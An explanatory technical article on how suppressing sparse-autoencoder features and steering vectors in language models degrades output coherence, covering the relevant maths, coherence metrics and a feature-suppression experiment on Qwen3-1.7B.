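# Why suppressing irrelevant features degrades language model coherence

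## Features, directions and the ways of suppressing them

Feature suppression changes what a language model writes without retraining it. Researchers find a direction in the model's internal activations that is associated with some property of the text, such as a topic or a tone, and subtract that direction while the model runs. They do this to find out what the direction contributes, and sometimes to remove unwanted knowledge or behaviour. The technique is a form of activation steering, in which researchers add a vector to the activations as the model generates text. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) lists degraded text at high steering strengths among the known limitations of activation steering.

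Suppressing a feature related to the task can be expected to do some damage, but damage is more surprising when the feature seems unrelated. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found a feature in Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, a small chat model, that fired mostly in answers about consciousness, reality and meaning. They labelled it "philosophy of mind" and subtracted it while the model wrote a recipe for tomato soup. Subtracting this feature alone at a moderate strength left the recipe much the same, as one would expect, since a soup recipe has no obvious use for the philosophy of mind. But when they also subtracted two companion features, some recipes turned into templates full of invented codes.

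Whether that is strange depends on what "feature", "subtract" and "nothing to do with" mean, and all three terms are less precise than they sound.

### The residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it holds a vector, which is a list of 2,304 numbers in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model often used in this literature. The vector passes through a stack of layers, 26 in that model. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) set out this description, and most later work assumes it. Layers can pass results to later layers only through the stream, so it works as a shared channel. *Talking Heads* traces how earlier layers in two models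 write features into small subspaces of the stream, which later layers then read.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and runs again. A change to the stream at layer 20 reaches every layer above 20. It also reaches later positions, because attention in each layer copies information from earlier tokens to later ones.

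Layers do not read the raw vector. In the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families the model first applies root-mean-square normalisation. For a vector $h$ with $n$ entries,

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)_i = g_i\,\frac{h_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_j^2+\varepsilon}}$$

where the $g_i$ are learned gains and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The denominator depends on the whole vector, so a big enough change along one direction rescales what a layer reads along all the others.

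### Features as directions

Feature suppression relies on the working assumption that a feature of the text corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the feature's strength corresponds to how far the activation vector extends in that direction. If $d$ is the unit vector in that direction, an activation vector whose component along $d$ is $12d$ carries the feature at strength 12.

The usual way to compare two directions $u$ and $v$ is their cosine similarity,

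$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are orthogonal (at right angles) and −1 if they are opposite. In high dimensions almost any two directions are close to orthogonal. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) gives the scale: two unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{2304}\approx 0.02$ by chance. A cosine of 0.1 is small by everyday standards and still several times that floor. Papers use "near-orthogonal" generously. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen apply it to their three features, whose pairwise cosines are −0.02, 0.11 and 0.24.

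A space of 2,304 dimensions has at most 2,304 mutually orthogonal directions, and language models seem to represent far more properties than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* studies how this is possible, using small networks and synthetic data. When features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, the networks store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. For example, suppose a network has two dimensions for five features. If all five are present most of the time, the network represents the two most important ones at right angles and drops the rest. If each is rare, it represents more than two, and their directions overlap. This overlap causes interference, which means that the reading of one feature picks up a little of every other feature whose direction overlaps with it.

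Nobody hands researchers a list of a model's features, so they train a second, smaller network to propose one. This is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. In the basic form that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give, an encoder turns the activation $h$ into a list of strengths $z$, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_E h+b_E),\qquad \hat h=W_D z+b_D$$

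Each column of $W_D$ is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of $z$ is that feature's strength at a given token. There are many more columns than dimensions. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so no strength is negative. Training minimises $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the total strength, which pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) uses 65,536 features for Gemma 2 2B. It uses a variant called TopK, which keeps only the largest strengths at each token (20 in this paper) and sets the others to zero.

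An encoder with a ReLU can produce a feature strength of zero but never a negative one, so it cannot assign a strength of −500 to a philosophy feature. The reconstruction $\hat h$ also only approximates $h$. The difference, $h-\hat h$, contains information the model may need, so a careful intervention leaves it in place when suppressing a feature.

### Four operations behind one word

Papers refer to suppressing, ablating, removing, clamping or negatively steering a feature. Researchers use at least four different operations, and these terms do not correspond neatly to them.

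Exact removal subtracts only the feature's contribution to the SAE's reconstruction at that token, giving $h'=h-a\,d$, where $a$ is the feature's strength there. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), which applies SAEs to robot control, writes the general form as $h'=h+\mathrm{Dec}(z')-\mathrm{Dec}(z)$, where $z$ and $z'$ are the lists of strengths before and after editing. Setting one entry to zero gives exact removal. The change is proportional to the feature's current strength, and the part of $h$ that the SAE did not capture is unchanged. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, use the same edit and call it zero ablation. They also multiply each strength by the length of its decoder direction, which matters when the SAE's directions are not of length one.

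Projection removes the entire component of $h$ along the direction $d$, $h'=h-(h\cdot d)\,d$, including any part the SAE does not attribute to this feature. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) calls this ablation too.

Fixed subtraction removes the same amount at every token, $h'=h-c\,d$, whether or not the feature is active. Most papers write it as an addition with a signed coefficient, so subtracting 500 units is a coefficient of −500. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen applied this method to the soup recipe at every position, including the formatting tokens that wrap the user's prompt. They chose the range of coefficients to suit the typical length of the residual vector, about 1,577 at that layer, rather than the feature's natural strength. On average the feature was only about 12 units stronger in the philosophical answers than in the answers about recipes, engines and tyres, yet the suppressing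 coefficients went down to −1,000.

Negative clamping sets the strength to a chosen negative value $-k$, but only at tokens where the feature is active: $h'=h-(a+k)\,d$ if $a>0$, and $h'=h$ otherwise. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, adopted it because the gentler option did nothing. They took a feature that fires on text about evolution and adaptation, and a biology question that the model answered correctly with a probability above 0.99. With the strength at zero the probability stayed above 0.99. The model switched to a wrong answer only when the clamped value reached roughly −18 to −20, although the feature's natural maximum on their biology texts was just under 11. (Clamping as such is a broader term. *AxBench* (2025) describes a version that sets the strength to a multiple of the feature's maximum, which serves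 to amplify a feature.)

Other researchers have also found exact removal to be weak. In a preliminary check for *Many Are My Names* (2026), ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour that the researchers already knew it was tied to. They attribute this to redundancy, since several features can carry the same information and removing one leaves the others in place. If they are right, redundancy helps explain why exact removal often has too little effect to study, and why so much of the literature uses large negative values instead.

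A small example shows how much the operations differ. Suppose the feature $d$ has strength 12 at one token and 0 at the next, while a second feature $e$, say for cooking, has strength 30 at both. Suppose also that the cosine between $d$ and $e$ is 0.1. Ignoring biases and reconstruction error, the activation $h$ is $12d+30e$ at the first token and $30e$ at the next. A later component reading along $d$ would find $h\cdot d$.

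| Operation | Where the strength was 12 | Where the strength was 0 |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | $12d+30e$ (15) | $30e$ (3) |
| Exact removal | $30e$ (3) | $30e$ (3) |
| Projection | $-3d+30e$ (0) | $-3d+30e$ (0) |
| Fixed subtraction, $c=500$ | $-488d+30e$ (−485) | $-500d+30e$ (−497) |
| Negative clamping to −20 | $-20d+30e$ (−17) | $30e$ (3) |

Exact removal leaves a reading of 3 because the cooking feature has a small component along $d$. Projection removes that remainder too, so it also changes the second token, where the philosophy feature was absent. Fixed subtraction makes by far the largest change in the table, and nearly the same change to both tokens. So a paper reporting that ablation left the text intact doesn't necessarily contradict one reporting that suppression badly damaged it.

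### What "irrelevant" can mean

People call a feature irrelevant to a task on at least three grounds: it is inactive during the task, its label has nothing to do with the task, or its direction is nearly orthogonal to the directions the task uses. A feature can meet one of these criteria and fail the others. None of them guarantees that a change along the feature's direction will have no effect on later layers.

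Inactivity is the clearest criterion for irrelevance. If the feature has strength zero at every token, exact removal and negative clamping change nothing, so they cannot degrade the text. Projection and fixed subtraction still alter the vector, and Guo and colleagues prove that the effect cannot be inferred from when the feature fires. Suppose the activations on ordinary prompts never vary along $d$. Take the function that computes the model's output from its activations, and add a term that depends only on the component along $d$ and is zero at that component's usual value. The new function matches the old one on every ordinary prompt, so observing those prompts cannot distinguish the two, yet it can respond in any way to a push along $d$. In their data, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the range of variation they had observed, but this is almost guaranteed with at most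 eleven prompts in a group. Activations from a large and varied corpus would cover many more directions, so the proof would apply less often.

A zero from the SAE may not mean that the property is absent. Karvonen and colleagues describe feature absorption, in which a feature for words starting with S might fire on 95% of such words and miss an arbitrary 5% because another feature fires on them instead.

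Labels are weaker evidence. Researchers get them by looking at the passages where a feature fires most strongly and describing what those passages have in common. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen drew the passages from their own set of model answers rather than a broad corpus, and they tested how stable the labels were. One companion of the philosophy feature was labelled "AI self-disclaimer". Two fresh instances of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 read its strongest samples without seeing that label, and both described introspective reflection on personal thoughts, with no mention of disclaimers.

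Even a good label describes only when a feature is active, so it may not predict what happens when someone changes the feature. *Many Are My Names* reports features for narrative text that bring out the model's assistant persona when pushed negative. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, a direction that separated fake from real almost perfectly had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction for intervening. Guo and colleagues give an example in which Gemma 2 9B completes a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Removing the feature ranked first by a standard statistical method barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403, with an edit a quarter of the size. They picked that example after the fact, but their aggregate results show the same pattern. Predictions from the model's gradients got the sign of a single-feature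 ablation's effect right in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for predictions from statistical association.

Low cosine, the last of the three, is a weak predictor of side effects, although it looks the most rigorous because it is a measurement. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models along some fifty behaviours each and scored the effect on a list of 67. Cosine between steering directions explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of five alternative similarity measures reached 23%. Part of the reason is that side effects are not symmetric, so no symmetric measure such as cosine can always predict them in both directions. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness increased the disclosure of uncertainty, while steering towards the disclosure of uncertainty reduced thoroughness.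 Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, made a similar comparison across four models and seven behaviours. Cosine had a modest correlation of 0.29 with the signed effect of steering one behaviour on another, but with the signs dropped the correlation was 0.04, indistinguishable from zero. Cosine therefore gives some indication of a side effect's sign but not of its size. Both papers used directions built by contrasting pairs of prompts or answers, not with SAEs, so applying the result to SAE features is an inference, though it seems a fairly safe one. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise finds that removing one refusal direction changes how strongly later activations express another that is orthogonal to it.

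Suppressing one feature can disrupt another, even when their directions in the residual stream are orthogonal, if a later neuron reads both. Let $d$ and $e$ be orthogonal unit vectors, and let the neuron compute $\mathrm{ReLU}((d+e)\cdot h)$. With $h=30e$, the neuron outputs 30. Subtracting $500d$ from $h$ lowers the neuron's input to −470, so it outputs 0 and no longer passes on any information about $e$.

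### Candidate causes

If a recipe falls apart when someone subtracts a feature it does not seem to need, the explanation could lie in several places. The literature offers these hypotheses:

- The subtraction drives the feature far below any strength it takes naturally, and later layers receive an off-distribution activation, an internal state unlike those they met in training.
- The subtraction changes the length of the activation, and normalisation then shrinks the features that the task does need.
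- The direction overlaps with directions the task uses, so that removing one feature also lowers or distorts the readings of others.
- Later layers respond to the missing or reversed feature. A component that normally pushes against it, for instance, may go on pushing with nothing left to oppose.
- The model takes its own output back in as context, so that slight damage at one token feeds the next and grows into repetition.

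More than one of these mechanisms can operate at the same time. A coefficient of −500 at every token could trigger all of them, and researchers cannot tell them apart just by increasing the coefficient's magnitude and observing that the text gets worse.

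## How incoherent output is recognised and how common it is under steering

Steered text can get worse in several ways, and each of the usual measures catches only some of them. When a paper reports that a model stayed coherent under steering, it matters which measure the researchers used.

### What damaged text looks like

The failures that researchers describe fall roughly into five kinds:

- A word repeats without end. Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, steered Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, between calm and stormy prose for an art installation based on a Joseph Conrad novella. One passage ended in a long run of the word "sailors", although the sampling settings penalised repetition.
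- Phrases recur in text that is still grammatical. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen amplified the feature they had labelled "AI self-disclaimer" in Qwen3-1.7B, one answer read "I ponder on the nature of self-examination and its implications" and then began the same sentence again.
- Placeholder text keeps the layout of a recipe or a set of instructions and fills it with invented codes. One of the soup recipes gave its main ingredient as "Tomato Vc. 100+".
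- Token salad strings together words that form no sentence. The sailors passage went through a stretch of it ("sailors splash sailors sailor splash") before the loop set in.
- The text stays fluent but leaves the question. The Conrad pastiche sometimes drifted to characters called Kael and Lyra under twin moons, and sometimes broke off to recommend a crisis hotline.

### Measures and their blind spots

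Loop and length rules are the simplest test. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's version flags an answer if it has fewer than 20 characters, or if it contains the same word at least six times in a row or the same character at least 21 times in a row. These rules catch the sailors example but miss the pondering sentence, because no word in it directly follows itself, however often the sentence repeats. In that run, with a coefficient of +500, the rules flagged none of the 96 answers, but only 12 had intact wording by a stricter test, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

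The lexical diversity ratio is better at detecting recycled phrases. It is based on the type-token ratio, the number of distinct words in a text divided by the total. The pondering sentence has ten words, all different, so ten copies of it have a type-token ratio of 10/100, or 0.1. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen divide the average for steered answers by the average for unsteered answers to the same prompts, because instructions naturally repeat more words than an essay does. The pondering run had a lexical diversity ratio of 0.46. When they rechecked their other runs, some that the loop rules had not flagged had only a third of the normal diversity.

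Diversity scores don't measure whether text makes sense, though. Incoherent text made of many different words scores well, and so does fluent text on the wrong subject. Invented codes count as new words, which can inflate the score of placeholder text. Short texts repeat fewer words, so an answer that breaks off early can also look unusually diverse.

Checking for repeated five-word spans is a stricter test of wording. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen call an answer lexically intact if no sequence of five words occurs twice and the type-token ratio is above 0.60. Even seven of the 96 unsteered answers failed this test. They chose the thresholds by inspection and have not calibrated them against human ratings. The span check would miss a loop that changes a word every few words, and placeholder text and token salad often contain no repeated span.

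Counting repeated spans within one answer also misses answers that repeat earlier ones. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) therefore measures repetition across turns of a conversation as well as within each turn. Under constant steering of Llama-3.3-70B, the share of repeated four-word spans within an answer rose from about 0.04 to about 0.18 by the ninth turn in a scenario about dismissiveness. It stayed below 0.05 in a scenario about dishonesty, so a result from one behaviour may not hold for another. *Selective Steering* (2026) also uses four-word spans. It adds a compression ratio, which penalises repetitive text, and a check for characters from foreign scripts.

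Likelihood looks like a more general measure. Researchers feed the steered text back into the unsteered model and calculate how surprising it is, token by token. For a text of $T$ tokens, the average negative log-likelihood is

$$\mathrm{NLL}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

where $p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to token $x_t$ after all the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of this number. Nonsense should be surprising and so should score high.

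The trouble is that repeated text is easy to predict. Once a passage has occurred in the context, a good guess for the next word is whatever followed last time. Suppose a passage occurs $k$ times, with an average NLL of $a$ per token the first time and a much smaller $b$ every time after that. For the whole text,

$$\mathrm{NLL}=\frac{a+(k-1)\,b}{k}$$

which approaches $b$ as $k$ grows. Take a bizarre passage with $a=4$, meaning that the model gave each token a probability of about 2%, and let $b=0.1$, or about 90%. Suppose an ordinary answer averages 0.8. With two copies the bizarre text scores 2.05, and likelihood correctly marks it as abnormal. With ten copies it scores 0.49, better than the ordinary answer.

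*Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) reports surprisingly low perplexity in looping text and concludes that perplexity alone cannot detect degeneration. *Selective Steering* treats perplexity above 2.0 as a sign of instability or collapse. The ten copies above have a perplexity of about 1.6, so this rule alone would not flag them.

Likelihood can still catch failures that the loop rules miss. The pondering answers passed those rules but had an NLL 6.8 times the baseline, presumably because the vocabulary was strange enough, and the repeats few enough, to keep the average high. But the unsteered model also assigns low likelihood to a coherent change of style, and Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that likelihood tended to favour recycled phrasing over a real change of voice. A researcher who selects steering settings by low perplexity may therefore reject good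 settings and keep ones that produce loops.

Of these measures, only judge ratings, in which another language model scores each answer, can catch fluent text on the wrong subject. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini score coherence from 0 to 100. They told it to give 0 to text that is not valid English, 50 to a confused or rambling answer, and 100 to an answer that shows clear understanding of the question and contains no hallucinations. Three people compared pairs of answers and agreed with the judge 91.7% of the time. However, each pair set an answer scored above 80 against one scored between 10 and 30, so the comparison doesn't show how well the judge separates closer scores, such as 80 and 60.

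The score can also reflect things other than coherence. The instructions penalise hallucination, which was one of the traits under study. One unsteered answer scored only 78 when the prompt had asked for a humorous assistant, though its only flaw was the jokes.

A judge that looks only for the intended effect can make much worse errors. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) warns that automated safety judges may count repeated words, strings of punctuation and empty formatting as successful steering. Wei and colleagues had the same problem with their measure of storminess, which could rate a broken passage as the stormiest, so they added a separate coherence rating.

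### How common the damage is

The broadest surveys test steering that adds a direction to bring out a behaviour, so they provide little evidence about suppression. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, from talking like a pirate to neuroticism. They computed each vector from contrasting prompts and added it at layer 15, and GPT-4.1 rated the answers from 0 to 100. Coherence averaged 49.3 under steering, compared with about 88 when they asked for the behaviour in the prompt instead. Relevance to the question averaged 44.0 under steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models.

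Those averages pool trials at coefficients from 1 to 20, so they depend on how many strong settings Bas and Novak included. Coherence and relevance fell steadily as the coefficient rose and approached zero at the top of the range. The behaviour itself was usually strongest at low to moderate coefficients, so for most behaviours the highest settings reduced quality further without strengthening the behaviour. In a test with a vegan persona, vectors computed from more examples could be used at larger coefficients before quality collapsed. This suggests that some of the damage comes from noise in the vector and could be avoided.

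Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that steers models using SAE features. Given a request such as "be funny", Auto Steer chooses which features to change and what values to give them. The researchers used 14 such requests on 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and told the models to write out their reasoning. GPT-4o-mini rated the coherence of the reasoning from 1 to 5.

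| Condition | 8B coherence | 8B accuracy | 70B coherence | 70B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 4.57 | 64.1% | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Request in the prompt | 4.62 | 66.2% | 4.94 | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 2.24 | 46.3% | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| Auto Steer and prompt | 2.52 | 52.9% | 4.41 | 79.0% |

The prompted models received the same requests and lost no coherence or accuracy, so the requests did not cause the damage. The damage from steering varied greatly by request. On the 8B model, steering towards humour reduced coherence to 1.4 and accuracy to 32.2%, while steering towards concision left accuracy at 60.8%.

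Across individual answers, coherence correlated with accuracy at 0.302 in the 8B model and 0.307 in the 70B model. Answers rated near 1 for coherence were correct 30–35% of the time, and answers rated 5 were correct 70–90% of the time. Sprejer and colleagues infer that steering disrupts the reasoning along with the wording. They may be right, but the correlation is weak evidence because it accounts for only about 9% of the variation. Part of the correlation may also come from the scoring, because answers without a properly marked final choice counted as wrong, and incoherent answers often lacked one. Sprejer and colleagues tested only the vendor's recommended steering strength and did not check the judge against human readers.

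In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) varied the steering strength in a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B. They added vectors at each of the first 16 layers, ran 313 prompts at each strength and counted an answer as coherent if a judge scored it above 50 out of 100.

| Strength | Coherent answers | Mean coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 of 313 (100%) | 94.05 |
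| 3 | 63 of 313 (20%) | 26.43 |
| 5 | 4 of 313 (1%) | 4.30 |

At strength 3, one answer began with the same formatting marker four times, and at strength 5, the answer to the same prompt began with a line-break tag and end-of-text markers. Because additions at 16 layers accumulate in the residual stream, these strengths are not comparable with a coefficient of 3 or 5 at a single layer. The sweep shows that a model can go from no detectable damage to almost total failure within a fivefold range of strength.

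These figures are hard to interpret without an unsteered baseline. Wei and colleagues had their model continue its own output for hundreds of steps, steering it towards calm with positive coefficients and towards storm with negative ones. Their judge flagged 65% of passages as degenerate under ordinary steering, 50% without steering and 44% when prompts alone set the mood. A fourth method, which generated several steered candidates and kept the one closest to the target mood, had a rate of 58%. The unsteered model mostly failed by drifting away from the story. Incoherent language increased most under ordinary steering, and lapses into assistant talk occurred almost only in steered text.

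### Suppressing a trait and amplifying it

Izawa and colleagues tested suppression and amplification with the same steering vectors, so the two can be compared directly. They used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser", a chronically defeatist character. They computed each persona's vector by subtracting the average activations under neutral system prompts from the average under prompts written to elicit the persona. They then added multiples of that vector to the residual stream at every token of the answer to amplify the persona, or subtracted them to suppress it.

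Suppression damaged coherence only when it was stronger than needed to remove the trait. Amplification damaged coherence at smaller coefficients, and the decline was steeper. This pattern held for all six personas in both models, but the severity varied. In sample answers from Qwen at a coefficient of +2.5, the humorous persona produced strings of "like, like" and scored 0.3 for coherence, while the defeatist persona still scored 37.

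Izawa and colleagues explain the asymmetry by where the two directions lead: amplification pushes the model towards extreme behaviour that it rarely produces, and suppression pushes it back towards neutral answers. The arithmetic supports this when the prompt asks for the persona. Let $\bar h_P$ and $\bar h_N$ be the average activations under persona and neutral prompts, so that the steering vector is $v=\bar h_P-\bar h_N$. Then

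$$\bar h_P-v=\bar h_N,\qquad \bar h_P+v=\bar h_N+2v$$

Under a persona prompt, subtracting the vector once moves the average activation to the neutral average, while adding it once overshoots both averages. Under a neutral prompt, adding the vector leads to the persona average and subtracting it overshoots. Yet Izawa and colleagues describe the negative direction as milder there too, so distance from these two averages cannot be the whole explanation. The judge may account for some of the difference, since a strongly expressed persona can lower a coherence score by itself.

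The neutral-prompt case is the closer parallel to suppressing an irrelevant feature, because the trait is already absent, but it still differs from the soup recipe in scale. A persona vector is as long as the natural difference between two kinds of answer, while Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's coefficients were many times larger than the natural variation in their feature. Izawa and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show that subtraction is mild at that larger scale.

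Standard benchmark scores mostly did not reflect the damage. MMLU scores moved by less than 0.5% for every persona except the hallucinating one, even at strengths where the text was already incoherent. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, fell modestly and only after coherence had collapsed. In Qwen, perplexity rose about equally in both directions, so it did not show the asymmetry. Sprejer and colleagues measured a large drop on MMLU, but they used a different steering method and required written reasoning, which gives errors more room to build up before the final answer.

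Izawa and colleagues suspected that the damage came from the place of intervention. The residual stream mixes the output of all earlier layers, so a vector computed there may carry a lot of material unrelated to the persona, and steering amplifies that material too. They looked for a narrower target among the attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer that each copy information between token positions. If $v_i$ is head $i$'s contribution to the persona vector at the layer's output, its score is

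$$s_i=v_i\cdot\sum_j v_j$$

which is large when the head pushes strongly in the same direction as the layer as a whole. In one layer of each model, the same three heads scored highest for all the personas. Izawa and colleagues call them style modulation heads.

They first tested removal by prompting the model to adopt a persona and setting the output of high-scoring heads to zero, starting with the three in Qwen's layer 20. The persona faded quickly, while coherence and MMLU scores held steady. Zeroing random heads did not remove the persona. These results show that suppression can remove a trait without reducing coherence.

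They then compared steering at five places, including the residual stream and the three heads alone. They scored each method by roughly its average control over the trait while coherence stayed at 80 or above. Steering only the three heads scored best in 11 of 12 conditions in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama, and the exceptions in Llama all involved amplifying evil, sycophancy or hallucination. For amplifying humour in Qwen, for example, the score was 17.8 with the usual residual-stream method and 60.7 with the three heads.

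The gain for suppression was more consistent. On a second version of the score, steering the three heads scored highest in all 12 suppression conditions across the two models. For hallucination suppression in Llama, steering the residual stream scored 13.7 and steering the heads scored 89.2. So although suppression is milder than amplification, suppressing a trait in the residual stream can still make the text much less coherent by the time the trait is gone. Izawa and colleagues also tried steering heads that push against the persona, thinking these might keep the text stable, but including them made the results worse in most cases.

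The larger models Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B have such heads in several layers rather than one. In Gemma, coherence did not drop even when the persona was at its strongest, so amplification does not always make text incoherent.

The head experiments fit the idea that unrelated material in the vector causes the damage, but they don't establish it. Izawa and colleagues compared how much control each method achieved at a given level of coherence, without matching how far each moved the activation. Steering three heads may do less harm because its direction contains less unrelated material, or because it changes the residual stream less.

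## An experiment that suppressed three nearly orthogonal features together

The broken soup recipes described earlier come from a comparison by Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen that can separate the direction of a change from its size. They were mainly interested in feature labels. Researchers usually check what a feature means by steering it alone at one typical strength, but Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that this check misses a lot. They therefore steered single features, sets of features and random directions, each at several coefficients, and called the design a steering grid.

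### The features and the prompts

The experiment used Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, which tends to mention consciousness and reality when asked open questions about itself, such as what fascinates it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen collected 100 answers to each of 20 introspective prompts and 20 practical ones. At least one of eight nouns, including "consciousness", "existence" and "meaning", appeared in 81.7% of the introspective answers and 0.3% of the practical ones.

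They then passed the answers through an SAE at layer 20 of the model's 28 and ranked its features by how much more active they were in the philosophical answers than in the rest. The SAE comes from *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen team's collection of SAEs. It has 32,768 features for a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions and keeps the 50 strongest at each token. The team trained it on the base model, before the further training that produced the chat model, so its directions may fit the chat model's activations less well.

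The joint test used three features: "philosophy of mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos". The first ranked highest, and the other two stayed within roughly the top twenty when the researchers resampled the answers. Steering each feature separately seemed to increase or decrease the same philosophical talk, although the three directions are nearly orthogonal.

Every comparison used the same six prompts. Three were introspective, and the other three were control tasks: write a recipe for tomato soup, explain how a car engine works, and describe how to change a flat tyre. For joint suppression, the model answered each prompt 12 times at each coefficient, giving 72 answers per coefficient.

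Since vectors add, subtracting the same amount of three directions is equivalent to subtracting a larger amount of one direction, their sum. If $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ are the unit directions and $u$ is the unit vector along their sum, then

$$h'=h-500\,(d_1+d_2+d_3)=h-500\,\lVert d_1+d_2+d_3\rVert\,u$$

and the length of the sum follows from the pairwise cosines:

$$\lVert d_1+d_2+d_3\rVert=\sqrt{3+2\,(-0.02+0.24+0.11)}\approx 1.91$$

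Joint suppression at −500 therefore moves the activation by about 955 units, nearly as far as suppressing one feature at −1,000. Because the directions overlap slightly, it lowers the component along each feature by 545 to 675 units instead of 500. Later layers receive only the total, so the joint condition in effect tests one particular direction, $u$.

### One, two and three features at a time

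Suppressing any one of the features at −500 left the control tasks intact, but suppressing all three at −500 degraded the control answers. Some recipes and tyre instructions turned into placeholder text, as in "Clamp Clamp (CUT CLAPD)". The engine explanations repeated phrases such as "high-pressure, and high-pressure", though none of the 12 triggered the loop rules. Words such as "consciousness" and "reality" disappeared from the introspective answers, 75% of which had contained at least one. The negative log-likelihood under the unsteered model, averaged over all six prompts, rose from 0.32 to 1.41.

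Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also ran a smaller sweep, suppressing the features two at a time, again at −500 and with 12 answers per prompt. They describe the results in words, without counts. The distances below follow from the cosines.

| Suppressed at −500 | Distance moved | Recipe and tyre | Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 500 | Intact | Intact |
| Two features | 700–787 | Mostly readable | Broken for every pair |
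| Three features | 955 | Placeholder text | Repeated phrases |

The damage grows with both the number of features and the distance, which increase together, so this sweep alone cannot show which one matters. Distance seems to explain at least the engine failures, because the engine explanation also broke when the researchers suppressed each of the three features alone at −1,000.

The amplification runs show that comparing conditions at the same coefficient can be misleading. At +500, the joint set put philosophical vocabulary into 32 of 36 control answers, while the philosophy feature alone put it into none of 45. At +1,000, where the single feature moves the activation about as far as the joint set does at +500, it affected 25 of 45 answers, which narrows the gap to 89% against 56%.

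### Matching the size of the change

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen addressed this problem with a matched-geometry control, which compared three interventions that lengthen the activation by about the same factor and rotate it by about the same angle, roughly 50 degrees. The interventions were joint suppression at −500, suppression of the philosophy feature alone at −1,000, and a push of the same length along a random direction. They drew 50 random directions and generated eight answers per prompt for each, 2,400 in all.

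The experiment used a strict detector to count placeholder text. It flags an answer that contains at least two bracketed codes in capitals, such as "(CCL)", or a quantity of the form "Vc. 100+".

| | Joint, −500 | Philosophy feature, −1,000 | Random, −1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm ratio | 1.51 | 1.57 | 1.58 |
| Cosine with original activation | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Placeholder text | 7 of 72 (9.7%) | 1 of 90 (1.1%) | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) |
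| Flagged by loop and length rules | 4.2% | 4.4% | 8.5% |
| Lexical diversity ratio | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Lexically intact | 11.1% | 1.1% | 13.2% |

The placeholder rate is much higher for the joint set (95% confidence interval 4.8–18.7%) than for the random directions (0.11–0.54%). Most of the six flagged random answers were false alarms. Three contained ordinary English in brackets, such as "fiscal year (FY)", two were loops that happened to include brackets, and one was a borderline placeholder. None of the seven flagged joint answers was a false alarm of that kind, so excluding the false alarms widens the gap. On the recipe prompt alone, the detector flagged 4 of 12 joint answers and 2 of 400 random ones.

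Even so, the Qwen result rests on seven flagged answers: four recipes, two sets of tyre instructions and one introspective answer. These are enough to distinguish the joint set from random directions, but only just enough to distinguish it from a single feature. The single feature's 95% interval (1 in 90 answers) runs from 0.2% to 6.0% and overlaps the joint interval, and Fisher's exact test comparing the two gives a p-value of about 0.02. With two fewer flagged answers for the joint set, the p-value would be above 0.05.

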